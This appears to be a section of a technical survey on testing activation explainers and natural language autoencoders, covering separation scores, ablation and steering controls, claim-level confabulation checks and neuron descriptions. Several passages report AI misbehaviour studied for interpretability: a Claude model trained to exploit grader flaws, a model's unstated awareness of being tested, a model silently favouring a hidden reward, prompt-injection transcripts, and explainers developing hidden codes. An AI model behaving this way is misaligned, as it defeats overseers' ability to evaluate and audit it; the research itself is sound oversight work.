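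A closely related input makes the test harder. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". The sentences contain the same words but give opposite answers to "Who lent the book?", so an explanation that only mentions the lending of a book doesn't help answer the question.

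They built 658 such pairs by finding texts with similar wording and writing one question for each pair that the two texts answer differently. Their autoencoders explained an activation from each text. A separate language model then answered the question from an explanation alone, choosing between the two answers. The score is the "hard-negative separation":

$$\text{separation} = \log \frac{p(y \mid z_{\text{matched}})}{p(y \mid z_{\text{mismatched}})}$$

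Here $y$ is the right answer for one text, $z_{\text{matched}}$ is the explanation for that text, and $z_{\text{mismatched}}$ is the explanation for its partner. The logarithm is natural, so the score is in nats. An explanation with no information about who lent the book scores zero.

Lek and colleagues tested autoencoders for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 8B. After the initial training on written summaries, the separation was about 0.6 to 1.1 nats, which means the right answer was on average about two to three times as likely with the right explanation as with the wrong one. Within a few hundred steps of reconstruction training, the separation rose to between 1.2 and 2.4 nats, which made the right answer three to eleven times as likely. The explanations also contained more false statements as training went on, so a higher separation doesn't mean that an explanation is more accurate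 overall.

The researchers split the separation into the benefit of the right explanation over none, and the harm done by the wrong one. The benefit grew from 0.19–0.29 nats to 0.31–0.49, while the harm grew from 0.44–0.83 to 0.91–1.86. It may look as though the measure mostly rewards misleading explanations. However, a large harm term is what one should expect from good explanations in this design. Each explanation is the right one for its own text and the wrong one for its partner. If it makes the reader 80% sure of "Alice", it leaves 20% for "Bob", the right answer for the other text. Without an explanation the reader is at 50%, so the two terms are

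$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.5} \approx 0.47 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \log\frac{0.5}{0.2} \approx 0.92$$

The separation, averaged over both texts in a pair, is the log odds that the reader gives to the right answer when it has the right explanation, so a benchmark could compute it without swapping anything. The test is hard because of how Lek and colleagues chose the questions. The logarithm gives a lot of weight to a few very confident answers, so builders should report accuracy alongside the separation.

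### Why a drop does not rule out text inversion

All of these controls test whether the answer depends on the activation, but answers produced by text inversion depend on it too. An explainer that recovered "Alice lent Bob a book" word for word and then answered the question would do extremely well on the hard-negative test. Its score would fall with a random vector, because there would be no sentence to recover, and with the partner's activation, because it would recover the wrong one. The score of an explainer that reads the target's conclusions would fall in the same way.

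This is a real possibility, since Li and colleagues reconstructed inputs almost perfectly from the activations for all tokens. Comparing targets that read the same text rules it out. In the Taboo experiment in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, explanations over the shared prompt text named the target's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions, and another target's word at no more than 2.8%. A benchmark that reports only the drop after a swap can support the claim that activations encode the input, but not that the target added something to it.

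### Removing one concept from an activation

Researchers can also remove one concept and leave the rest of the activation alone. They first need a direction for the concept, for example the average difference between activations for people from Norway and for people from elsewhere. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) removes the direction for a language with this formula:

$$h' = h - \big((h - \mu)^\top d\big)\, d$$

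The vector $d$ has length 1 and points in the concept's direction, and $\mu$ is a reference point, such as the average activation. The formula calculates how far $h$ lies from $\mu$ along $d$ and subtracts that much in the same direction. If the explainer relied on this part of the activation, its explanation should no longer mention "Norway" but should still mention the suitcase.

As a control, the researcher should subtract a random vector as long as the piece removed for Norway. Applying the same formula to a random direction would remove almost nothing, because in a space with 4,096 dimensions a typical vector extends only about 1/64 of its length along a random direction. Even the length-matched control may be too weak. Eftekharizadeh found that a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced most of an effect that random directions did not reproduce.

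Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, show how often a result passes the easy part of such a test and fails the rest. They looked for features inside six models that detect ungrammatical sentences, across 13 kinds of error. They removed the best candidates and, as a control, equally many random features. A real error detector had to meet three conditions at the same layer:

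- Removing it makes ungrammatical sentences more likely, by more than the control does.
- Removing it barely changes grammatical sentences.
- Its effect is larger on the ungrammatical sentences than on the grammatical ones.

Depending on the model, between 6 and 13 kinds of error met the first condition with statistical significance. Only one kind of error, in GPT-2, met all three. Most of the features affected sentences in general. For an explainer, the equivalent conditions are that "Norway" disappears from the explanation, that other correct details stay, and that the edit changes answers about Norway more than other answers.

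If the explainer still names Norway after the researcher removes the "Norway" direction, the result is hard to interpret because a model may represent the same concept in several ways. Alice's activation may also contain traces of Oslo or fjords, from which the explainer can infer the country.

The opposite operation is to build an activation for a concept that no input mentioned. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does this with analogies such as "Paris is to France as Rome is to Italy". The researchers combined the activations of the first three terms ("Paris", "France" and "Rome") and checked whether the explanation named the fourth, "Italy". Since "Rome" alone might lead an explainer to mention Italy, they also explained the third term's activation by itself. In the analogies where those explanations never named the fourth term, 77% to 82% of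 explanations of the combined activation did.

### Other layers and positions

The target model processes text from left to right, so an activation can't contain information about words that come later. Activations from before the relevant word therefore provide a control that needs no artificial vectors. If an explainer outputs "Norway" for the activation at "Monday" in "On Monday morning, Alice is packing her suitcase", it must be a guess. Activations from "Alice" onward may contain the country, so a correct answer there is less surprising.

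Comparing explanations across token positions can also show whether they respond to the right part of a text. The study of informative tokens used transcripts in which someone had inserted a malicious instruction into a user's message. Explanations were 13 to 66 times as likely to describe the threat for tokens inside the inserted instruction as for tokens outside it. But on another dataset, Tensor Trust, the ratio was below one. The original prompt in that dataset tells the model to guard an access code, so explanations of ordinary text could count as descriptions of the threat. A position control therefore needs a question whose answer appears in only one part of the text.

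Changing the layer tests both where the information is and whether the explainer can read that layer. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports only a mild advantage for middle-to-late layers when explainers are trained to read Qwen3 4B at six different depths. Results for particular concepts can vary much more from layer to layer. Bazzani and Mossing trained an autoencoder on layer 24 of Qwen3 8B, but it named some Taboo words more reliably from early layers that it wasn't trained on. When they injected one of 58 concepts at layer 12, the autoencoder's explanations of layers 12 and 18 mentioned the concept more often than its explanations of layer 24.

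Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw a similar effect with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded it. Explanations from just before the model's midpoint mentioned the flawed grader, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual flaws, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but not the grader. Failing to find information at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the target model lacks it. But trying many layers and reporting the best result gives the explainer extra chances to guess correctly, so researchers should choose the layer using separate data.

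### Damage that looks like missing information

An explainer may fail on a changed activation because the vector is unlike any it has processed before, even if the change removed nothing relevant. This could happen with a blank vector, a random vector or an activation with a piece cut out. The score would fall, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the missing information was essential.

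*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* reports that models can detect two common kinds of interference, randomly zeroed numbers and added random noise. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), researchers asked models to identify which of several labelled positions had received an injected vector. When the researchers inserted a random word in the text instead, the models identified its position in only 1% to 11% of trials. The researchers conclude that the models detect an unusual activation rather than an out-of-place word. An explainer might likewise respond to how unusual a vector is rather than to its content.

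Swapping largely avoids the problem of unnatural activations, because each swapped activation comes from a real input. If the explainer reads many activations at once, the researcher should swap the whole set, since a mixture from two sentences would be unnatural. After removing a concept, the researcher can ask the explainer an easy question about something that should have survived. If the explainer can no longer identify packing as the sentence's topic, its failure to say "Norway" is weak evidence about the removed concept.

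Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, suggest measuring how far an intervention goes. They pair each input with one that has the opposite answer, and set a single value inside the model to

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a_1 + a_2}{2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}(a_1 - a_2)$$

where $a_1$ is the value for the original input and $a_2$ the value for its partner. The dose $\lambda$ is 1 for the original, −1 for the partner and 0 halfway between. Within this range the value stays between two that really occur. Setting it to zero or to an average lands at a different dose for each prompt, so researchers who do this don't know how strong their intervention was.

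One could apply the same idea to explainers by gradually blending Alice's activation into Pablo's. The probability of "Norway" should fall as the probability of "Chile" rises. If both fell sharply partway through, the blending itself would be the more likely cause. This would extend the method of Ahmad and colleagues, who change single values. A blend of two whole activations may be unnatural even when both original activations are real.

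Removing something inside the target and letting the model keep running can also understate how much the removed part mattered, because other parts of the model often seem to compensate. Researchers call this self-repair. If removing "Norway" from one layer doesn't change what the target writes, the concept may still have mattered.

### Changing the target and watching the explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran indirect checks on test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 by changing how suspicious the model should be and examining the explanations of its activations. They explained activations at 50 random tokens of each response, and a grader looked for references to being tested. They counted the whole transcript as aware if even one explanation contained such a reference.

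The team compared 16 evaluations with ordinary use. Two of 50 transcripts (4%) from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, counted as aware of being tested, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested in its output.

**Steering.** The team made a vector from the difference between a prompt that says the model is being tested and a similar prompt that doesn't. They added it to the model's activations, or subtracted it, at a tenth of the typical activation length. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the vector raised the model's measured awareness of being tested and subtracting it lowered it.

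Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, it turned a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just run the experiment in a lab. Measured awareness was lower or unchanged on all eleven, though several differences were within the noise.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state tracks whether the model is being tested or in real use. But they argue that this state need not be a belief about being tested, because a state that represents artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would change in the same way.

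This objection applies less to steering than to the other two checks, because steering doesn't change the prompt. General disruption is also unlikely to explain the result, since adding and subtracting the vector had opposite effects. But the team added the vector at every layer, including the one the explainer reads, so the explainer may have read "this is a test" from the added vector. That would show that the explainer can detect the idea when it is present, but not that the idea was present in the unsteered model. A stricter test would add the vector only at an early layer, replay the same response word for word, and read a later layer.

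The researchers also warn that they haven't shown the measure to be calibrated, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time. The rule that one flagged explanation in 50 is enough to count a transcript as aware is arbitrary and strongly affects the numbers. If each explanation had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 39% of transcripts would count as aware.

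The measure can also be too low. In the blackmail scenario, the model openly wrote that it might be in a test in more transcripts than the measure flagged. The random sample of fifty tokens often didn't include the relevant passage, and even explanations of the tokens right next to it didn't mention a test. The researchers therefore recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

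### Editing the explanation and watching the target

Autoencoders also allow a test in the other direction. If an explanation describes something that affects the target's behaviour, editing the explanation should make it possible to change the behaviour. The reconstructor turns both the original explanation $z$ and the edited one $z'$ into activations, and the difference between them becomes a steering vector:

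$$\Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z') - \mathrm{AR}(z), \qquad h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit before Opus 4.6 had written the second line. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, and steered the model at that one position. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and mostly chose "mouse" or "house".

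The steering worked only about half the time and produced some odd results, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation entirely with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked on Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The autoencoder for Opus may therefore have been trained at a layer where the plan had less influence.

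The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector might just have made the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoided this problem because its edit included neither "odd" nor any particular number. The system prompt said that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one, without mentioning the reward. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the explanations and steered with the average of the five resulting vectors. The model then gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

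Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captures a belief that influences the choice. Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading, in which the vector acts like a warning added to the prompt that even numbers are penalised. The model would follow such a warning whatever it had believed before. The effect is also fragile. Small changes to the prompt alter how often Opus gives even numbers, and the experiment doesn't appear to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

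Steering that works in one format is also weak evidence about what a vector controls. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, made steering vectors from multiple-choice questions on social norms, in which A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". When they reassigned the letters, the vectors mostly pushed models towards the original letters rather than the original meanings. On a different dataset, the meanings had the larger effect. The reward experiment would be more convincing if the same edit also worked when odd numbers earned the reward, or when the choice was between two words.

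In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) ran a more detailed test on Qwen3 1.7B, which often interrupts its reasoning with "Wait" to check its work. The autoencoder's explanations end with a prediction of what comes next. Vitenko replaced that prediction with one of two fixed texts, one predicting doubt and the other predicting the next step of the solution. The table shows how often the next paragraph began with doubt after a single weak steering intervention.

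| Vector added | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before a paragraph starting with "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit towards doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit towards continuing | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Each edit had the effect its text described, and the random vector had little effect. Vitenko kept the edits weak because at higher strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt, and it was no longer possible to tell whether an effect came from an edit's meaning or from disruption.

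Vitenko then averaged the "continuing" edits from 35 points in one solution into a single vector, and added it throughout the model's reasoning on other problems. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model wrote 45.8% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points. Subtracting the vector produced more doubt. A vector built the same way from the "doubt" edits did not, even though a single doubt edit had worked, so the meaning of an edit does not always predict its effect.

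These experiments show that the reconstructor can turn text into vectors that influence the target, but they are weaker evidence that the explainer described the target correctly. In one of Vitenko's examples, the explanation quotes a sentence that the model never wrote. Vitenko also used the same steering text for every activation, and acknowledges not testing whether handwritten text would work as well without the explanations. Vectors from unrelated problems corrected Gemma's maths errors about as well as vectors from the same problem, so future experiments should make the same edit to an explanation of an unrelated activation and compare the results.

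## Checking the statements in an explanation

Most of the tests so far use a question with a known answer. An autoencoder produces several paragraphs about an activation without being given a question, and each statement may be true, false or too vague to judge. To score these paragraphs, researchers split them into single claims and compare each claim with the target model's input.

### From free text to labelled claims

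Lek and colleagues, who built the pairs of texts like the one about Alice, Bob and the book, also developed a way to score whole explanations. They adapted it from FActScore and VeriScore, two methods for checking the facts in long texts written by language models. One language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, plays three separate judges:

1. The source-support judge reads the explanation and the target's text up to the point where the activation was taken. It lists the distinct claims and labels each one. A claim is supported if the text states or implies it, contradicted if the text is incompatible with it, and unsupported otherwise. For the first two labels, the judge has to quote the passage it relied on.
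2. The utility judge reads the explanation and a multiple-choice question, but not the target's text, and picks an answer.
3. The writing judge reads only the explanation. It marks unclear sentences, statements that conflict with each other, and repetition or filler, and has to quote the words at fault.

If the utility judge also had the target's text, it could answer from that text, and even an empty explanation would look useful. Anyone can use the quotations to check a label against the text. "Unsupported" labels come without quotations, so they most need checking by hand.

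Suppose an explanation of "Alice is packing her suitcase" makes four claims:

| Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is getting ready for a trip | Supported | The text implies it |
| She is taking her clothes out of a suitcase | Contradicted | "packing her suitcase" |
| She is from Norway | Unsupported | The text doesn't mention her country |
| The next sentence will name a destination | Not assessed | It is a prediction about later text |

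Lek and colleagues call their main measure assertion risk:

$$\text{assertion risk} = \frac{\text{contradicted} + \text{unsupported}}{\text{supported} + \text{contradicted} + \text{unsupported}}$$

In this example, the measure is 2/3. The result depends on how the judge divides the text, since "Alice, a Norwegian doctor, is packing" could be one claim or three. A second measure, the share of the explanation's tokens that fall inside contradicted or unsupported claims, depends less on how the text is divided.

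Benchmark builders should use the same judge and prompt for every method they compare, and check a sample of the judge's labels by hand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the grader used to detect signs of test awareness this way. Two of them labelled 186 explanations themselves and agreed with the grader on 97%.

### Useful explanations made mostly of unsupported claims

The next table shows results for the autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. The utility judge answered questions about the text (such as its topic, its tense or whether it contains a certain name), picked the true continuation from ten candidates, and predicted whether the target would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. The behaviour column is an F1 score, which penalises missed cases and false alarms. All figures are percentages.

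| Target model | Questions about the text | Continuation | Target's behaviour | Assertion risk | Tokens in unsupported or contradicted claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4 | 98.0 | 82.7 | 92.6 | 74.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7 | 96.6 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 67.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7 | 98.2 | 84.1 | 76.3 | 55.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 | 99.0 | 65.1 | 76.4 | 56.9 |

An explanation can be mostly false and still useful, because a reader often needs only the general subject to pick the right answer from a short list. One text said that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but a reader would still learn that the text is about somebody's real name, which could be enough to recognise the continuation. An auditor who copied one of the names into a report would make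 a serious mistake.

### Does training make the claims less reliable?

Lek and colleagues also trained their own autoencoders for three models and scored them every 100 steps. A "confabulation index" rose as the reconstructions improved, with a correlation of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, by contrast, found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

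The results conflict less than they seem to, because the index includes more than false claims:

$$I(t) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{R(t)}{R(0)} + \frac{D(t)}{D(0)}\right]$$

$R(t)$ is the assertion risk at training step $t$, and $D(t)$ is the number of writing defects per explanation. The assertion risk was already high at step 0, when reconstruction training began, and rose by at most 11 percentage points. Writing defects rose by 0.71 to 1.00 per explanation, to about 1.5, so they at least roughly doubled. Most of the rise in the index therefore came from worse writing, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that writing quality declined steadily. The correlations are weak evidence that better reconstruction causes confabulation, since any two quantities that rise throughout training will be correlated.

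The two groups still disagree somewhat about the claims themselves, with one finding a flat rate and the other a modest rise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied Claude models, used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge and counted claims that were verifiably false. Lek and colleagues studied smaller open models and also counted claims that the text neither supports nor contradicts. Either the choice of models or the method of counting could explain the disagreement.

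A third measurement suggests that claims become less truthful during training, at least for Qwen2.5 7B. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 score the truthfulness of each claim from 0 to 1, with generous partial credit, and skip claims it couldn't judge. The average fell from 21% at the start of reconstruction training to 7.6% at the end. They used a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's standard recipe for this model, so longer training might have given a different result. None of the three groups, however, found that ordinary training makes the claims more truthful.

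### False statements can still rebuild the activation

The reconstruction score is computed without comparing the explanation with the text, so a false statement doesn't lower the score if the reconstructor ignores it, and raises it if the statement helps the reconstructor.

Zhang and Turner initially trained an autoencoder on descriptions that Claude had been told to make related to each text but entirely false. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. After this initial training, the autoencoder explained 33% of the variance in the activations, compared with 61% for an ordinary one. After reconstruction training, it explained 68%, compared with 70% for the ordinary one, but its claims had an average plausibility of only 0.7%, compared with 7.6%.

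Zhang and Turner suggest two reasons why false descriptions worked so well. First, the descriptions contained a little truth. Even when told to lie, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an autoencoder trained only on the closing paragraphs, which describe the last token, reached 67%. Second, the false statements may follow a pattern. If texts about crafts reliably lead to claims about fishing villages, the reconstructor can learn that those claims indicate a text about crafts.

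Training removes text that is useless for reconstruction. In another experiment, every initial description ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Within 100 steps, the sentence had disappeared from all the explanations. A love of Carthage expressed throughout the descriptions lasted only slightly longer. Explanations have a length limit, so words that are the same for every activation take up space that could hold information useful to the reconstructor. This suggests that training can remove a fixed bias in the initial descriptions, but it doesn't show that training removes false details that vary from text to text.

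Comparing autoencoders for different models leads to the same conclusion. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 explains less variance (61%) than Zhang and Turner's ordinary autoencoder for Qwen, but far more of its claims are true.

### Four directions

The reconstruction score can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues show this with an activation that has only two numbers and is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). The reconstructor has to output a vector $u$ of length 1, so its squared error is

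$$\lVert h - u \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,h \cdot u$$

Without an explanation, the expected error is 2 whatever the reconstructor outputs, because the four possible activations average to zero. Suppose an explanation correctly describes the activation as horizontal. This halves the number of possibilities, which is one bit of information. If the reconstructor outputs "right", its error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half. If it outputs "up", its error is 2 every time. The expected error is still 2 in both cases, so the explanation doesn't reduce it.

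In general, the lowest expected error is

$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of all the activations that fit the explanation $z$. Information that leaves this average unchanged can't improve the score. The example doesn't show that training favours false statements, and real activations, with thousands of numbers, may rarely cancel out so neatly.

Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a copy of the activation with random noise added. The reconstructor uses the explanation to help remove the noise. Suppose the activation points right, and the noise has moved it to (0.55, 0.5), which is almost as close to "up" as to "right". At the noise level in their illustration, the best estimate without an explanation is about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. With the explanation "the activation is horizontal", the reconstructor can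 rule out "up". Its best estimate becomes (0.91, 0), and the error falls to 0.01.

The reconstructor doesn't need the explanation when there is very little noise, and its task is the same as ordinary reconstruction when there is only noise. Flow-NLA therefore adds up the errors over a range of noise levels. In the four-direction example, the word "horizontal" then scores almost exactly one bit, which is the amount of information it carries.

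| Target model | Assertion risk, standard training | Assertion risk, Flow-NLA | Writing defects, standard training | Writing defects, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Apertus 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

Accuracy on questions about the text stayed within one percentage point of its level under standard training. The score for predicting the target's behaviour fell by 2 points for Qwen and 4 for Apertus, and rose by 2.4 for Gemma.

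This is an improvement, but most claims still lack support, and the new reward doesn't require claims to be true either. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the noise, because Flow-NLA also scores explanations with a running average of recent versions of the reconstructor. The standard recipe uses only the current version, and this change might have made training more stable.

### Which claims to believe

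Researchers can also use the reconstructor to test single claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted one claim at a time from explanations for Opus 4.6 and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. Deleting a true claim raised the error more on average than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated ones. But the results for individual explanations were so noisy that the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any one claim.

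Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced claims with false alternatives instead of deleting them. If $r(z)$ is the reconstruction score of an explanation and $z_{\neg c}$ is the same explanation with claim $c$ changed, the test measures

$$\Delta r(c) = r(z) - r(z_{\neg c})$$

Dingeto calls a claim "grounded" if the score falls by more than a set threshold. The score runs from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The explanations from the released Qwen2.5 7B autoencoder scored 0.84, but only about 2% of their 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 raised the share to only 4.2%.

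Some of the other 98% may still be true. The reconstructor may not use a true detail if it can infer that detail from the rest of the explanation, and a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But probes recovered specific facts much less accurately than the general subject. Most likely, many details were missing from the activation and the explainer invented them. Generating five explanations and keeping the most truthful one lowered the share of false claims only from 74.7% to 68.8%.

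The edits need checking too. One model that Dingeto tried as an editor changed only the intended claim in 68% of cases. In most of the others it also rewrote the surrounding text, and these extra changes made about seven times as many claims look grounded. Another model made valid edits 99% of the time.

An auditor can also use two simpler signs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found:

- Claims about themes are more reliable than claims about details. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about other details. One explanation correctly stated that a text was about Korean historical records, but named a source that the text didn't mention.
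- Claims that recur are more reliable. The researchers explained the activations at the last ten tokens of each text. Claims from the final explanation that also appeared in earlier ones were more likely to be true.

If a claim recurs in the explanations of neighbouring tokens, that is limited evidence that it is true, because the tokens' activations have a lot in common and may lead the explainer to make the same mistake each time. Relying on repetition can also favour themes over details, since a theme usually persists from one token to the next. A benchmark should therefore check whether repeated details are more reliable than other details.

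### Hidden codes

Because the explainer and the reconstructor train together, they could develop a code in which words or punctuation carry information that a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewording explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes should break a code that depends on particular words or their order. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, and the difference didn't grow during training. Removing contradictions or shortening explanations to two or three sentences worsened the reconstructions more, but those changes also remove ordinary information.

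Dingeto found much the same for the released Qwen autoencoder. Paraphrasing preserved 89% of the reconstruction score, while hiding the words that carry the meaning preserved only 4%.

These tests can miss a code made of false statements. Dingeto found such codes in small models trained on artificial stories, where the truth about every detail was known. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, but the explanation put her at a market with a mirror. Changing "market" or "mirror" made the reconstruction worse, so the reconstructor had evidently learned to use these false details. A French translation would still mention a market and a mirror, so translation might not remove the code.

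To detect codes like this, Dingeto trained a second reconstructor that had never received this explainer's output. Between 53% and 89% of the coded claims were grounded with the original reconstructor, but only 8% to 23% were with the independent one, while true claims stayed grounded. Codes appeared in all five standard training runs. This doesn't show that large autoencoders have them, but the same test would help explain Zhang and Turner's result. An independent reconstructor should do much worse on their false descriptions if those worked because of a private pattern, and nearly as well if they worked mainly because they quoted the last word correctly.

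### Statements too vague to be wrong

An explainer can reduce its assertion risk to zero by writing only "this is a text in English". *Faithful Activation Verbalization* gives the example of a sentence about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards, held on 9 March 2002 and hosted by Carl Reiner. The statement "An award ceremony was held" is true but leaves out nearly everything, while one that names the wrong host is specific but false. The study therefore uses separate questions about the gist and the details of each text. It also compares the names and numbers in the reconstructed text with those in the original, which requires no judge.

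Bauer and colleagues test for both failures in AObench. One evaluation checks whether an oracle invents details about the target's reasoning, and another checks whether its description is specific enough to be wrong. Improving one score can worsen the other. When they replaced the oracle's training questions, its answers became more specific, but its hallucination score at first got worse, probably because a judge could now mark its claims as false. After all their changes, both scores were better than at the start. They warn that language models are unreliable judges of vagueness and recommend reading a sample of the answers.

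A more objective approach is to check how often the same statement would be true of other texts. If a true claim also fits a share $q$ of a large, varied collection of texts, its value is

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{q} \text{ bits}$$

The claim "The text is in English" might fit 95% of the collection and carry 0.07 bits of information, while "Someone is packing a suitcase" might fit one text in a thousand and carry about 10 bits. The values of overlapping claims can't simply be added up, but an average for each explanation would reveal an explainer that avoids mistakes by making claims that fit most texts. The hard-negative test is a stricter version of this idea because it compares nearly identical texts.

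Generic words cause the same problem when researchers search explanations for a known answer. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* tested models that each had a different secret word. For Qwen2.5 7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the explanations of models with some other secret word. A high success rate on the "book" model therefore means little until researchers account for these false positives.

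Vague answers and invented ones also need different remedies. Sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree can remove inventions that vary between samples, but vague answers will easily pass this check.

### Claims that the text cannot settle

All the confabulation rates above concern claims about the input. Lek and colleagues exclude predictions about later text and claims about hidden computation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their results don't cover claims about what the model is thinking. Auditors most want to check these excluded claims. An explainer that often invents names might be equally unreliable about the target's suspicions or more reliable about them, and the false-claim rate doesn't measure this.

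The label "unsupported" is also ambiguous. "She is from Norway" gets this label even if the target retrieved Alice's country while reading her name, which would make the claim privileged information. Reporting more such information would worsen an explainer's assertion risk, even though an explainer that only restated the sentence would get a perfect score. Even a contradicted claim could be accurate if the target had misread the text.

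Benchmark builders should therefore report contradicted and unsupported claims separately. They can then use sibling models to test whether some of the unsupported claims are invented.

Another option is to check claims against the activation itself. Dingeto trained a small model, Pythia-160M, so that a probe could reliably detect whether certain words had occurred in the recent text. A new probe then distinguished true claims about these words from false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 for a model without this training. It still reached 0.95 on false words chosen to keep the reconstruction score as high as possible. But the method requires further training of the target model, works only for content chosen in advance, and shows only that the activation contains the information, not that the model uses it.

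A different method can sometimes confirm an explanation's claim about hidden computation. In one of Anthropic's tests, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492. The model gave the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before the tool replied. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much different internal signals contribute to an output. The graph showed a signal for "ends with 91" while the model was still reading the problem, and this signal affected the final answer more than the tool's result did. The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers interpret this as the model noticing the mismatch rather than planning to deceive,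 but the graph doesn't test that interpretation.

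## Testing descriptions of neurons and features

A judge can compare an explanation of a single activation with the text that produced the activation. A description of a neuron or feature, such as "fires on words for colours", is a claim about every text the model might process. Researchers can test only some of those texts, so its score depends on which ones they choose.

The simplest component is a neuron, a unit inside an MLP that outputs one number for each token and "fires" when that number is above zero. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) mentions one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Many researchers therefore describe the features found by a sparse autoencoder instead. This is a small network that turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly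 all zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list. Each number measures how strongly one feature is present, and researchers hope that each feature stands for a single concept.

Unlike a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder produces no text, so a separate language model, the explainer, writes the descriptions. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) give the explainer 40 short passages on which a feature fired, with the relevant tokens highlighted, and ask it what they have in common. The only information from the target model is which passages and tokens activated the feature. A description may therefore fail to match its feature, or it may match a feature that reflects patterns in the text rather than anything the target model learned.

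### Predicting when a component fires

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. They scored each description by simulation, in which a reader, also GPT-4, uses the description to predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token in some passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. More than a thousand descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, according to OpenAI's summary of the study.

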